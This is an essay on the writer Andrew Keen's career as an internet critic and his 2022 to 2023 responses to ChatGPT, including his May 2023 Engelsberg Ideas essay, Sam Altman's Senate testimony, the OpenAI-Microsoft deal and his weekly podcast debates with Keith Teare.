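# Andrew Keen's early reactions to ChatGPT and generative AI, 2022 and 2023

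## Keen's criticism of the internet before ChatGPT

Andrew Keen is a British-American writer and podcast host who became known in 2007 for *The Cult of the Amateur*, an attack on blogs, Wikipedia and YouTube. He wrote three more books about the internet, and by late 2022 he was publishing a new interview almost every day on his podcast, Keen On (later Keen On America). When OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT that November, he had been arguing about Silicon Valley for fifteen years. His remarks about AI in 2023 draw on these books, though his complaint had changed a good deal between the first and the last.

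Keen became a critic of the internet after his own internet company failed. He studied history in London and political science at Berkeley, taught at several American universities, and then founded Audiocafe.com, an internet music business whose backers included Intel and SAP. It folded in April 2000. Accounts differ on when it began. Fortune's *An Internet to love and hate* (2014) gives 1995, but a very hostile review, Columbia Journalism Review's *The astroturf Cassandra* (2012), cites two company press releases from 1999 that put the founding in November 1998. The press releases are probably the better evidence. The date matters only because Keen's standing as a critic rests partly on his early involvement in the internet business.

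By his own account, Keen broke with Silicon Valley at a camping weekend for industry insiders hosted by Tim O'Reilly, the businessman who did most to promote the phrase "Web 2.0". Keen arrived with a sleeping bag. "Two days later, feeling queasy, I left an unbeliever," he wrote in his first book, in a passage quoted by Prospect's reviewer.

### Amateurs against experts

Web 2.0 means the internet from the mid-2000s onwards, in which users supply the content of blogs, social networks and similar sites. The phrase came out of a brainstorming session led by O'Reilly in 2004. Prospect explained that the first internet companies had mostly sold things, while the new ones helped people create and share. Enthusiasts called this democratic. Keen wrote in a February 2006 magazine essay that Web 2.0 resembled Marx's picture of communist society, because its message was that everyone, even people with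 no training, could and should be an artist.

Keen developed that jibe into a book the following year, *The Cult of the Amateur*. He argued that free content was draining the income that newspapers, record labels and film studios used to pay trained people to make and check their work. Craigslist, a free classifieds site, took the small ads that had supported local papers, YouTube took viewers from television, and piracy took sales from musicians. As these institutions shrank, Keen argued, readers would lose the editors who separated sound reporting from rubbish, and an anonymous blogger could sway public debate on the same footing as an expert. He called the end point a "dictatorship of idiots", a future in which everybody takes part online and few have anything to say.

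Keen also made an economic complaint in the book. Columbia Journalism Review's *Too Much Power to the People?* (2007) quotes his line, "What is free is actually costing us a fortune." He doubted that the "new winners", among them Google, YouTube and MySpace, would ever replace the jobs and revenue of the industries they were undermining. But in 2007 the money mattered to him chiefly because it paid for good journalism and good music. He put most of the blame on amateurs, and less on the companies that helped them.

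The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, one of the people Keen had criticised, made the most damaging reply. The blogger Mills (2007) quotes its main argument in *Keen not so sharp, Lessig takes him down*. Keen tells readers that they need institutions, such as established publishers, to signal what they can trust, but Lessig found Keen's own book, published by Doubleday, "riddled with falsity", from plain factual errors to gross misreadings of other people's work. Lessig then opened a wiki where anyone could list further mistakes, so amateurs were now checking a professionally published book.

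One careless book does not show that editors are useless, but Keen's argument depends on professional gatekeeping being a fairly good guide to reliability. The reviewer for Prospect also challenged this premise, on the grounds that volunteers had compiled Wikipedia without such gatekeepers and it was generally accurate. If professional editors let many errors through and an encyclopedia without them is mostly right, then the distinction between amateurs and professionals is a weaker guide to reliability than Keen's argument requires. His economic argument holds up better. The same reviewer granted that the internet was undermining newspapers' business, though not that Wikipedia and YouTube in particular were to blame.

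Keen reassessed the book himself in November 2024, in *Andrew Keen revisits Cult of the Amateur*, episode 2253 of his podcast Keen On, with the writer David Masciotra as guest host. According to the Keen On America show note, Masciotra called the book prescient, while Keen concentrated on what it got "blatantly wrong", such as its dismissal of Google's purchase of YouTube. Lessig had found a different fault. Keen did not withdraw the larger charge, and according to the note, both men agreed that the book's account of the damage Web 2.0 did to culture and politics still matters. The note also mentions the idea of a twentieth-anniversary rewrite, a "Cult of the Amateur 2.0" for the age of AI.

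Keen's mistake about YouTube follows naturally from his 2007 argument. Someone who thinks amateur video is worthless will think $1.5 billion (the show note's figure) is a silly price for a site full of it. Keen had underrated the value of owning the site, and his next two books move steadily towards that subject.

### From culture to power

*Digital Vertigo* (Keen, 2012) opens with Keen looking at the body of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, which is on permanent display at University College London on Bentham's own instructions. Keen concludes that social media users have done much the same to themselves. Bentham also designed the Panopticon, a circular prison in which an inspector could watch any cell at any moment, so that prisoners would behave as if someone were always looking. Keen argues that Facebook and Twitter have rebuilt the Panopticon as a playground, where people willingly publish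 their location, tastes and friendships, and lose the privacy and solitude in which a personality forms. He calls this condition "hypervisibility".

Most of this is still cultural criticism, in which Keen portrays users as vain and sees the harm as being to their character. But in the opening chapter he also argues that social media is a "dream come true" for the founders and investors who profit from all the personal data. He names Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, Biz Stone of Twitter and Mark Pincus of the games company Zynga, and likens Stone to a medieval landowner, an "information baron". Keen also attacks the few "super-nodes" who get most of the public's attention. In a review of *Digital Vertigo*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2012) observed that Keen repeatedly confesses to wanting to be a super-node himself, which weakens the attack.

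The evidence for psychological harm was also weak. The Christian Science Monitor's review of *Digital Vertigo* points out that Keen cites a 2007 study in which heavy users of social networks felt less involved in their communities, but omits other studies that found the opposite. He also treats a 59 percent fall in teenagers' use of e-mail as a retreat from private conversation, without mentioning that Facebook and Twitter both offered private messages.

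(A point of vocabulary: Keen borrows from Hoffman the label "Web 3.0" for social networks that run on real identities. It has nothing to do with Web3, the plan, popular around 2021, to rebuild the internet on blockchains so that no company controls it. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep jointly.)

By the time *The Internet Is Not the Answer* was published in January 2015, the focus of Keen's criticism had shifted to power. In his account, the internet began with public research money and a sense of common purpose. In the early 1990s the American government handed control of the network's backbone to commercial providers, venture capitalists invested heavily, and companies settled on advertising to make money from free services. The result, he argues, is a winner-take-all economy, in which one or two firms capture most of the revenue and power.

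Keen's main example is Rochester, New York, the home of Kodak. The philosopher Selinger (2015) recounts in *Blaming the Internet Is Not the Answer* that Keen compares Kodak's 145,000 unionised workers in 1989 with the thirteen full-time employees of Instagram, the photo-sharing company that Facebook bought in 2012 for a billion dollars. People were taking more photographs than ever, but the money from photography went to a handful of owners. Keen adds that the number of professional photographers and artists on newspaper staffs fell by 43 percent between 2000 and 2012. Users give Instagram their data in exchange for the "free" product, and the company needs very few employees because software does the work.

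Keen calls selfie culture a lie, but a much smaller one than the economics behind it, and he finds the most disturbing consequences in "the quantifiable realm of jobs, wages, and profit". In 2007 he accused the people uploading videos of wrecking the culture. Keen (2016), in the paperback of *The Internet Is Not the Answer*, instead calls the web's users its "victims rather than beneficiaries" and says Instagram, Facebook and YouTube have packaged them up as the product. He still makes the older cultural complaint, condemning "voyeurism and narcissism" and the rule of the mob on the same page where he condemns Apple, Google and Amazon as monopolists.

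Selinger, who teaches in Rochester, thought that Keen ran the two together for emotional effect, and had sharper criticisms of the case study. He objected that Keen barely mentions the decisions of Kodak's own managers, and that Keen blames the internet for lost pensions that have more to do with how little the American state provides. He also pointed out that making cameras still takes workers now that they are built into phones, which low-paid workers in countries such as China assemble. That last objection seriously weakens the comparison. The thirteen people who wrote and ran the app did not replace 145,000 people by themselves, and a fair count would have to include the factory workers. This correction weakens Keen's claim about vanished jobs more than his claim about who ends up with the profits.

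Waters (2015) reports in *Attacking the excesses and distortions of the Internet* that Keen wanted a wave of legislation like the one that restrained the American robber barons a century earlier. Waters saw little appetite for such laws in the United States and somewhat more in Europe.

### Remedies, and a first look at AI

In *How to Fix the Future* (2018), Keen proposes five remedies for the internet's problems, which DataEthics' *How To Fix The Future According to Andrew Keen* lists as regulation, competitive innovation, social responsibility, worker and consumer choice, and education. He draws hope from history. Child labour in cotton mills, tainted meat from slaughterhouses and deadly American cars all seemed an unavoidable part of progress until public pressure and better engineering brought them under control. Keen found people doing the same for the internet in Estonia, in Singapore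 and in the office of Margrethe Vestager, the European commissioner who was pursuing Apple and Facebook.

Reviewers noticed the change of tone. In *How Do We Ever Escape Surveillance Capitalism?*, the journalist Cohen teased Keen about making a "pivot", as start-ups do to find a bigger audience, and Keen conceded that it was a fair question. In the book, he places himself among the "realists and reformers rather than utopians or dystopians". He may also have had less need to be provocative. Slager (2018), in *Introduction Seije Slager to Andrew Keen*, remarked that opinions that had once sounded like trolling sounded like mainstream analysis after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited the data of millions of Facebook users.

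Keen was by now using the term "surveillance capitalism" for a business model that offers free services in exchange for personal data and profits from that data. He explained it in a lecture that spring at Singapore Management University, which the university summarized in *Fixing the future* (2018). He said that start-up founders of the 1990s, himself included, had thought they could give everything away and sell advertising. "It was a fraud model," he said, though it worked for Google and Facebook because they knew so much about their users. He expected the model to break, as the American car industry had, but neither company had suffered such a decline by the time ChatGPT appeared. He also expected young people to rediscover privacy, as they had vinyl records.

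Keen's 2018 book already discussed AI, though not as its main subject. Roberts (2018), in *How to Take the Internet Back From the Tech Companies*, describes a dark passage on how an explosion in artificial intelligence could soon "snuff out humanity"; the phrase is the reviewer's, and Keen's own wording may have been milder. Keen also called for reform of the labour laws that cover gig workers and for a serious discussion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, employed or not. The book includes an appeal from the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price, whom Kirkus Reviews quotes, for venture capitalists to apply a moral criterion when they invest in AI.

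Keen's own position is clearer in the Singapore lecture. He said technology had made whole occupations obsolete without creating enough jobs for the people who lost them. But he thought there were things machines could not take over. An algorithm might work out that someone is ill, he said, but it "can't sit down with a patient and talk to them". He also said it has no empathy or agency, and cannot think for itself or be conscious. Four and a half years later, people could test for themselves whether a machine can hold a conversation with a patient, but philosophers still argue over whether one can be conscious.

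### ChatGPT, and how to read what Keen said about it

OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT online for free on 30 November 2022. Users could type a question or an instruction in ordinary language and get back fluent prose, a poem or working computer code. It ran on a language model, a program trained on an enormous quantity of human writing to predict the next word, which OpenAI then tuned using people's ratings of its answers. ChatGPT was the first product to familiarize the general public with generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or other content after training on large collections of it.

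Keen published one essay on ChatGPT under his own name, in May 2023, and it is the only place where he sets out his full argument. Almost every week he also discussed the technology news with Keith Teare, an entrepreneur who writes the newsletter That Was The Week. Dozens of other Keen On episodes are interviews in which Keen mostly asks guests about their books or ideas. Many of these conversations and interviews survive only as audio with a short published description.

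An episode title or show note may give the guest's opinion, or nobody's, so it counts as evidence of Keen's view only where the wording attributes that view to him. In one Keen On America note, for example, Keen talks to Teare about growing optimism in Silicon Valley over a rebirth around generative AI. This establishes the topic, but not whether Keen shared the optimism or mocked it. The note to the 2024 episode on *The Cult of the Amateur* attributes the YouTube mistake to Keen by name, so it counts as evidence on that point, but it attributes the proposed rewrite to no one. Even Keen's own words on tape call for some caution when they are questions, since the podcast advertises him as an asker of "impertinent questions" and a host can ask a hostile question without agreeing with it.

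## The May 2023 essay on ChatGPT

Keen published *ChatGPT: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* in the online magazine Engelsberg Ideas in the week of 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee. The essay is under a thousand words long and much of it is mockery, but it also gives reasons for a testable forecast that generative AI will concentrate the economy even further than Web 2.0 did.

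Keen starts with Silicon Valley's shift in interest to AI. For several years the Valley had talked about Web3 and cryptocurrency, whose supporters promised to return the internet to its decentralised beginnings. Keen calls this "quaint nostalgia" and says AI has swept it away. He describes Altman as the Valley's "newly-crowned prince" and notes that Bill Gates has announced that the Age of AI has begun. "Promises, promises," Keen writes. "We've heard it all before."

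He then turns to language, starting with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that philosophical problems arise when "language goes on holiday". Wittgenstein was warning philosophers against detaching words from their everyday use. Keen makes a pun of the remark, saying that now that a machine can write, human language has gone on holiday, perhaps for good. He takes a more useful idea from George Orwell, who thought that the abuse of language was both a political problem and a symptom of bad politics. Keen applies this to the people selling AI, arguing that whatever ChatGPT produces, Altman's own words are human and have a political meaning.

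Keen says that Steve Jobs, Tim Berners-Lee, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk all promoted their technology "in the language of justice", as something fairer and more open than what came before. He argues that the public instead got a winner-take-all economy and surveillance capitalism, as he had concluded in his 2015 and 2018 books. He points out that OpenAI, despite its name, has now taken Microsoft's money and will build its technology into closed Microsoft products such as the Bing search engine. "First as Web 2.0 tragedy, then as Generative AI farce," he writes, adapting Marx's line about history happening twice.

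Without the jokes, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. For fifty years Silicon Valley has sold its technologies as ways to make society fairer and more open.
2. In practice a few companies took the money and power, and the public lost its privacy.
3. OpenAI makes the same promise, and its deal with Microsoft already contradicts it.
4. Microsoft and Google are now in an AI arms race, with Google spending tens of billions of dollars on its own chatbot, Bard.

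Keen concludes that the economy will probably become even more top-heavy, with "one or two trillion dollar tech firms" selling technology to the public and calling it empowering.

### OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023

The third premise rests on facts about one deal, which Keen reports more confidently than the evidence allowed. He writes that OpenAI took $10 billion from Microsoft, "thereby valuing" it at $29 billion. Both numbers appear in Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023), which described talks that could still fall apart. When the companies announced the deal two weeks later, Microsoft (2023) wrote only of a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment", and OpenAI (2023) gave neither an amount nor a valuation. *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023), published on the day of the announcement, also treated the $10 billion as official.

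Microsoft first disclosed the size of its commitments to OpenAI, $13 billion in total, in a filing for the quarter that ended in September 2024, where GeekWire found the figure in a footnote. That total includes $1 billion from 2019 and another investment from 2021, so about $10 billion for 2023 is plausible. Microsoft had paid only $11.8 billion of the total by the end of March 2026, according to om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026).

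Keen also calls OpenAI a "once non-profit" and "now for-profit" start-up, which is half right. In its January statement, OpenAI described itself as a nonprofit-controlled "capped-profit company", meaning that investors' returns had a ceiling. Altman told the senators the same in May and added that he held no equity, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The nonprofit's board had enough control to dismiss Altman briefly that November.

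The terms Semafor reported, however, show why someone might think OpenAI's legal form made little difference. Microsoft would take 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment. After that, Microsoft would own 49 percent, other investors another 49 percent, and the nonprofit parent 2 percent. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who testified beside Altman, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI was now "largely beholden to Microsoft". Although Keen was wrong about OpenAI's structure in May 2023, he was right about where it was heading. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the company has since restructured as a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

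### Whether the pattern predicts anything

The second premise covers too many cases. It fits Facebook well but not Apple's early computers, which Apple sold without needing to know anything about the buyers. Berners-Lee gave the web away, and nobody owns it, though companies have built very profitable businesses on it. Web3, the essay's opening example, made perhaps the boldest promise of openness, and by Keen's account it went out of fashion. Keen also mentions that Google overtook Microsoft as the most lucrative software company twenty years earlier, so dominant firms can lose their place.

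The pattern still holds among free services funded by advertising, and its cause is fairly well understood. A social network becomes more useful to each member as other people join, which economists call a network effect. The biggest network therefore tends to keep growing, and anyone who leaves it leaves their friends behind.

ChatGPT has little of this. Altman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that "this is not social media" and called ChatGPT a "single-player experience". He had an obvious interest in the distinction, since the senators were discussing their failure to regulate social media, but he seems right. A user gains almost nothing when a friend signs up, and can easily try a competitor. Semafor had raised the issue in January, when it was unclear how AI companies would create the "moats" and "network effects" that keep competitors away.

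Altman himself gave a different reason to expect concentration when he told the senators that only a small number of companies would be able to train the most advanced models, "just because of the resources required". Training takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can pay for. The fourth premise, the arms race, therefore supports Keen's conclusion better than the fifty years of history do. However, it suggests a handful of very rich companies and gives no particular reason to expect only one or two.

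Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey made much the same argument as Keen that week, but more carefully. He told the hearing that he had seen the promise of democratising technology fail "time and time again". AI did not seem to him to offer even that promise, because building it takes so much power, energy and money. Altman replied that the use of AI would be democratising, since thousands of small businesses could build products on OpenAI's models for very little money. This answer is weak because small businesses also built on Facebook and Amazon without making those companies less powerful, and a business that depends on OpenAI's models has to accept OpenAI's prices and rules.

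The privacy half of the pattern is harder to apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI was charging subscribers and software developers, and Altman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it had no advertising business. He said OpenAI was so short of chips that it would "love it" if people used ChatGPT less. When Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever carry ads, Altman answered, "I wouldn't say never." In the essay, Keen puts ChatGPT next to Google and Facebook and leaves readers to draw the comparison, without accusing it of spying on anyone.

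### The warnings Keen credits, and the ones he leaves out

Keen allows for one "potentially significant" difference from Web 2.0. He writes that in the early 2000s there was very little responsible discussion of what would happen once everyone could publish on the internet, whereas in 2023 people like Geoffrey Hinton were warning about AI. Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems like ChatGPT, had left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the dangers.

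This is an odd thing for Keen to write. His 2007 book, *The Cult of the Amateur*, warned about exactly that, and newspapers and magazines reviewed it widely. Nicholas Carr had already given a similar warning in "The Amorality of Web 2.0" (2005), as had Jaron Lanier in "Digital Maoism" (2006). Perhaps Keen was thinking of the years before those essays, or perhaps he no longer counted his book as responsible conversation.

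The contrast would be stronger if it were about who was speaking. The early critics of Web 2.0 were mostly writers with no say in how the companies behaved, while the warnings in 2023 came from people who had built the technology. Altman asked for a government agency that could grant and revoke licences for powerful models. Senator Dick Durbin said at the hearing that he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

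But this is in tension with Keen's main fear. Marcus told the senators that regulation could burden AI companies so heavily that "only the big players can do it". Altman warned of a similar danger, and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Keen does not consider that if the rules went wrong in the way both men described, the responsible voices would have helped to produce the concentrated industry he predicts.

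Keen also says little about what the warnings were. The essay deals with concentrated power, lost privacy, lost jobs and the abuse of language. Hinton also worried that machines might become more intelligent than people and escape human control, and the pause letter had raised the same possibility in March. Keen reduces all this to "unintended consequences" and doesn't argue either way. The essay is so short that this is weak evidence of what he thought, and his 2018 book had at least touched on the end of humanity.

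His silence about culture is more surprising. A program that writes fluent but unreliable prose for free looks like a perfect target for Keen, who wrote *The Cult of the Amateur*. Others took up the subject at the hearing he cites. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked Altman how local newspapers would survive if AI companies used their work without paying, and Senator Marsha Blackburn asked the same on behalf of Nashville's songwriters. Marcus said researchers had already found about fifty websites whose news came from bots.

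Even Keen's pages on language discuss Altman's words rather than ChatGPT's output. Marcus made the stronger political point that a model's answers depend on its training text, so "those who choose the data will make the rules". The essay contains almost none of the cultural criticism found in Keen's early books.

### Jobs and Worldcoin

Near the end of the essay, Keen reports that Altman "confessed" to Congress that new technologies "will destroy jobs". Keen puts the latter phrase in quotation marks, but it does not appear in Altman's spoken testimony. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Altman said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, would "entirely automate away some jobs" and create new ones "that we believe will be much better". Capelouto (2023) reported both predictions on the day of the testimony.

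The missing half matters because Keen goes straight on to describe a future in which everybody is permanently on holiday. Altman had told the senators nearly the opposite. He said that GPT-4 was good at tasks, not whole jobs, and that he was very optimistic about the jobs of the future. He may well have been too optimistic. Marcus thought so, and expected AI to replace a large share of human jobs eventually, though he suggested that the necessary technology might be fifty years away. But a writer who wants to attack Altman's optimism has to report it first. Lawrence Lessig had made a similar complaint about Keen's treatment of other people's work in 2007.

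Keen asks, "But who will pay for this brave new AI world of worklessness?" His answer is Worldcoin, a start-up that Altman co-founded. It planned to scan people's irises to give each person a single identity, and then hand out a free digital currency. Keen calls it "creepy" and describes it as AI combined with universal basic income. His last line is the question in his title.

In 2018 Keen had called for a serious discussion of basic income, so he presumably did not object to the idea itself. The joke is that the man whose company automates people's work would also hand out the money, in exchange for data about their bodies. Keen had described the same bargain at Google and Facebook, with less intimate data. The joke is the closest the essay comes to connecting AI with surveillance capitalism.

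This is an unfair account of Altman's policy, since he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that softening the effect on jobs would take "mostly action by government". It holds up better as a worry about Worldcoin. The company launched its currency in July 2023, two months after the essay, and in 2024 the Spanish and Portuguese data-protection authorities ordered it to stop collecting iris data. Later that year its founders renamed it World. By then they were promoting it mainly as a way for people to prove online that they are human, rather than as a source of income for people without work.

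### The forecast in late 2026

Keen's phrase "one or two trillion dollar tech firms" most naturally means one or two firms, each worth a trillion dollars, but it could also mean firms worth one or two trillion dollars each. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, were both already worth more than a trillion dollars when he wrote, so the number of firms is a better test of his prediction than their size.

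On size, OpenAI has come close to a trillion-dollar valuation. Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026) reported in September that investors had offered to value the company at $1.2 trillion and that OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. By 1 December, OpenAI had lowered its target to $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had not completed the round, but the target is more than forty times the $29 billion that Keen found remarkable.

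The number looks wrong, because the United States alone has at least three strong competitors in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese companies publish capable models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public on 8 June 2026, after Anthropic had done the same, and The Straits Times expected "a trio of trillion-dollar listings" (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic*, 2026). The Business Times named growing competition from Anthropic and Google among OpenAI's challenges (*OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic*, 2026). Google is still competing despite Microsoft's money, which Keen said was meant to finish it off.

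In January 2023 Semafor expected fierce competition from companies like Stability AI, a smaller start-up. But the rivals The Business Times names are Google itself and a company that had Google's backing by May 2023, as Booker pointed out at the hearing. This is roughly what one would expect if the cost of training decides who can compete.

The firms are also less independent than their number suggests. Microsoft still owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, according to om.co, and Dataconomy reports that Microsoft has invested $5 billion in Anthropic. Both companies buy computing power from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Anthropic has agreed to buy $30 billion worth, and TechBriefly puts OpenAI's additional commitment at $250 billion, about nineteen times what Microsoft promised to invest in OpenAI.

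Keen's essay describes Microsoft as trying to win the AI market through OpenAI. By 2026, Microsoft had a stake in two of the leading competitors and was renting computers to both. It was also exposed to OpenAI, which accounted for 45 percent of the $625 billion in future business that Microsoft had under contract in January 2026, according to Dataconomy.

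## Weekly conversations with Keith Teare about the AI boom

Keith Teare is a British-American entrepreneur and investor who has spent thirty years in the technology industry, which Keen criticises. In 1994 he opened what Keen, in *Kill Bill or Kill Keith?*, calls the world's first internet café. He later co-founded the technology news site TechCrunch, where Keen On started in 2010, according to Keen On America's *That Sounds Incredibly Boring* (2026). He now runs SignalRank, an investment company, and That Was The Week. In a Keen On America note, Keen calls Teare, who expects technology to turn out well, a "techno-determinist", meaning someone who thinks people can do little to change technology's course.

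The weekly conversations are a better guide to changes of mood than Keen's May 2023 essay, which gives his opinion at one moment. They show what he and Teare thought worth discussing before either knew how things would turn out. The notes for 2023, though, are only a sentence or two each and have no transcripts.

### From dawn to bubble

A few weeks after ChatGPT came out, Keen and Teare recorded an end-of-year episode, Lit Hub's *A Crypto Winter and the Dawn of the AI Age*. A crypto winter is a long slump in cryptocurrency prices. The subtitle is "How Silicon Valley Will Remember 2022", so the title is a guess about how people there would come to see the year. Keen opened his essay five months later with the same change in fashion from crypto to AI.

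The note for the week of 20 January 2023 is one of the few that attribute a thought to Keen. According to Keen On America (2023), "Andrew imagines the possible 'dawning of a new era'" in Silicon Valley. The words "imagines" and "possible", and the quotation marks around "dawning of a new era", make this a weak endorsement. He and Teare also discussed how ChatGPT was about to transform the world, the future of Google's search engine, and a virtual-reality headset that Apple might release that year.

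The tone grew even more excited in February, when one episode was called "From Doom to Bloom". On the 10th, Keen and Teare discussed "how AI is now unstoppable", according to the Keen On America note. The word was a natural one for either man to use that week, as Google had announced Bard on Monday and Microsoft had unveiled its new version of Bing on Tuesday.

Another February episode discussed "ChatGPT hysteria" and a possible AI bubble, and one in March was about unrestrained Big Tech. Within about two months, the subject had gone from a new dawn to a possible bubble. Neither man had necessarily changed his mind. A technology can spread everywhere while most of its investors lose their money, as Keen knew from the failure of his own internet company.

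### The pause letter and a future without work

At the end of March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, asked its newsletter readers to sign an open letter alongside the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The signatories wanted all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months (*FLI open letter*, reposted by Stein-Perlman, 2023). They argued that AI able to compete with humans could pose "profound risks to society and humanity", and that nobody was planning for it carefully enough. Elon Musk also signed, according to Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023).

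The *FLI open letter* defends a pause as workable by pointing out that society "has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects", and a footnote gives human cloning as an example. The comparison is not very close. Few companies stood to make money from cloning people, whereas Microsoft and Google were already racing each other to sell AI, and no large laboratory agreed to the pause.

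Keen and Teare discussed the letter on 1 April, in episode 1405. The Keen On America note describes a conversation about "the absurdity" of trying to pause generative AI and why "we should be optimistic" about a future in which nobody will have to work. Seven weeks later, Keen published the essay mocking a "brave new AI world of worklessness". If the note gives his view, he either changed his mind in that time or was not serious on one of the two occasions.

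The wording doesn't make clear whose opinion this was. Keen "talks to Keith about" the absurdity of a pause, just as he had talked to him in February about AI being unstoppable. The "we" who should be optimistic could be Keen and Teare, or everybody. Other notes from that year are clearer. In Keen On America's note to episode 1762, from mid-2023, "Keith acknowledges" that AI might be the most important technological development since the internet.

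The two halves of the April note form a consistent argument. The signatories had asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", and clearly expected the answer to be no. Someone who looks forward to the end of work would answer yes, and so would see one less reason to pause.

Teare certainly held that view later. In May 2026 he wrote an editorial imagining a society in which people work only if they choose to and basic necessities are no longer scarce. This time the Keen On America note gives Keen's reply. He called the idea "incredibly boring" and said he had no wish to live in a society like that. His remark doesn't prove what Keen thought in April 2023, but it is consistent with the essay he published that spring, so the optimism about a future without work was most likely Teare's.

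Even if Keen had briefly liked the idea of not working, this would conflict less with his essay than it seems to, because there he mainly asked who would pay for all the leisure. He could have liked the idea and still doubted that Silicon Valley would fund it. He did not clearly object to the leisure itself until 2026.

It is harder to say whether Keen thought the pause absurd. His essay credits the people warning about AI, but many people who welcomed the warnings still thought a six-month halt impractical. The note does not attribute the word "absurdity" to either man, but the recording includes what Keen told Teare about the pause.

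Episode 1478, on 5 May, raises the same difficulty. It compared the regulation of AI to King Canute, who in legend could not stop the tide. The comparison suggests that regulators will fail. That view would suit Teare, who was still arguing in 2026 that government cannot keep up with technology. But Keen had admired the European regulator Margrethe Vestager in 2018, and nothing in writing shows whether he had since lost faith in regulators like her.

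AI was not the main topic every week. Between the episodes on the pause and on Canute, Keen and Teare discussed the death of magazines, DVDs and BuzzFeed News, and the expected demise of Twitter, according to the Keen On America note to episode 1449. Keen was evidently still thinking about the decline of professional media that spring, although he hardly mentions it in his essay.

### Abundance and the OpenAI board crisis

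By October, Keen and Teare were debating whether to celebrate or mourn abundance. Episode 1806 dealt with "the costs and benefits of abundant artificial intelligence", according to Keen On America. The idea is that once a program can answer questions or write code for almost nothing, these services stop being scarce and everybody can afford them. The obvious drawback is that people who used to sell the same services lose their income. In 2007, Keen had argued that free content was doing this to journalists and musicians. The episode note doesn't include either man's position. In November, Teare was talking about "the beginning of the end of the pre AI age", according to the Keen On note to episode 1856.

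On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*). Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the cause was a "breakdown in communications", not malfeasance or anything to do with the company's finances or safety practices. *Archive for November 17, 2023* (2023) reproduces Axios's report of the memo. It also quotes an account of a staff meeting that left some employees thinking Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, may have felt Altman was commercialising the software too quickly.

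Hundreds of employees threatened to resign unless the board took Altman back, and within days it did. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* described the result as "a barely modified status quo" and agreed with the common view that the directors had overreached and explained themselves terribly.

Keen and Teare discussed the affair on 24 November, in episode 1866. In the Keen On America note, Teare talks about "the capitalism versus anti-capitalist fight" that the crisis had set off. He may have meant the public quarrel that followed the firing, in which people argued about whether a nonprofit should be able to overrule a company's investors and staff. If he was explaining the firing itself, he went beyond the evidence, because neither the board nor Lightcap mentioned a dispute about profit, and the employees were only guessing at Sutskever's motives.

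The directors' decision did not last, which also supports the suspicion in Keen's essay that OpenAI would give up its founding ideals for money. The crisis was the best evidence on this question from 2023, but the note does not include Keen's opinion of it.

### The disagreement after 2023

Keen appears as "Andrew" in the notes from 2023, but in many of the later ones he writes as "I", which makes his side of the argument much easier to follow. The third-person summaries still need some care because not all of them are in his words. In spring 2025, when Teare predicted that AI would sweep away the publishing industry, Keen wrote "I'm not sure" and pasted in a summary of their conversation by Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, as an example. Claude therefore wrote the line in that Keen On America note saying that "Andrew remains skeptical" about the creative value of OpenAI's new image generator.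 A year later Teare presented an episode with a bot imitating Keen, which Keen called "chillingly authentic" in *Paybacks a bitch baby*.

Keen gave his bluntest early verdict in an undated Keen On America note, probably from 2024. Teare had conceded that investors were paying too much for AI start-ups. Keen went further, asking what AI was good for at all, and wrote that "the current answer, I suspect, is: not very much". Teare was no longer making that concession in another Keen On America note, probably from September 2025, where he defends $3 trillion of investment in AI as "predestined" and Keen counts himself among the "traditional tech naysayers".

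In August 2025 the two men disagreed about whether AI was changing anything. "Keith says everything, I say nothing," Keen wrote in the Keen On America note. By the note's own account, OpenAI had restored an older model that week because users missed its personality, so "nothing" was an exaggeration. Keen was thinking mainly of power. He opened the note with a list that included "winner-take-all economics" and a Stanford-educated elite, and according to the summary below it, ten deals were taking 40 percent of venture capital. He had made the same argument in his 2023 essay, with older figures.

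They also disagreed about whether AI is dangerous. In *Can Keith Teare Convince Jonathan Rauch That AI Is Benign?*, Keen reports Teare's argument that a language model only calculates which word is likely to come next. Teare argues that it has no awareness or plans, so it is no cleverer than a calculator, and any harm comes from the people who use it. Keen had said something similar in his 2018 lecture in Singapore. But when Teare declared in spring 2026 that AI is not dangerous, Keen replied in *Just Say It Out Loud* that he was "certainly not so sure".

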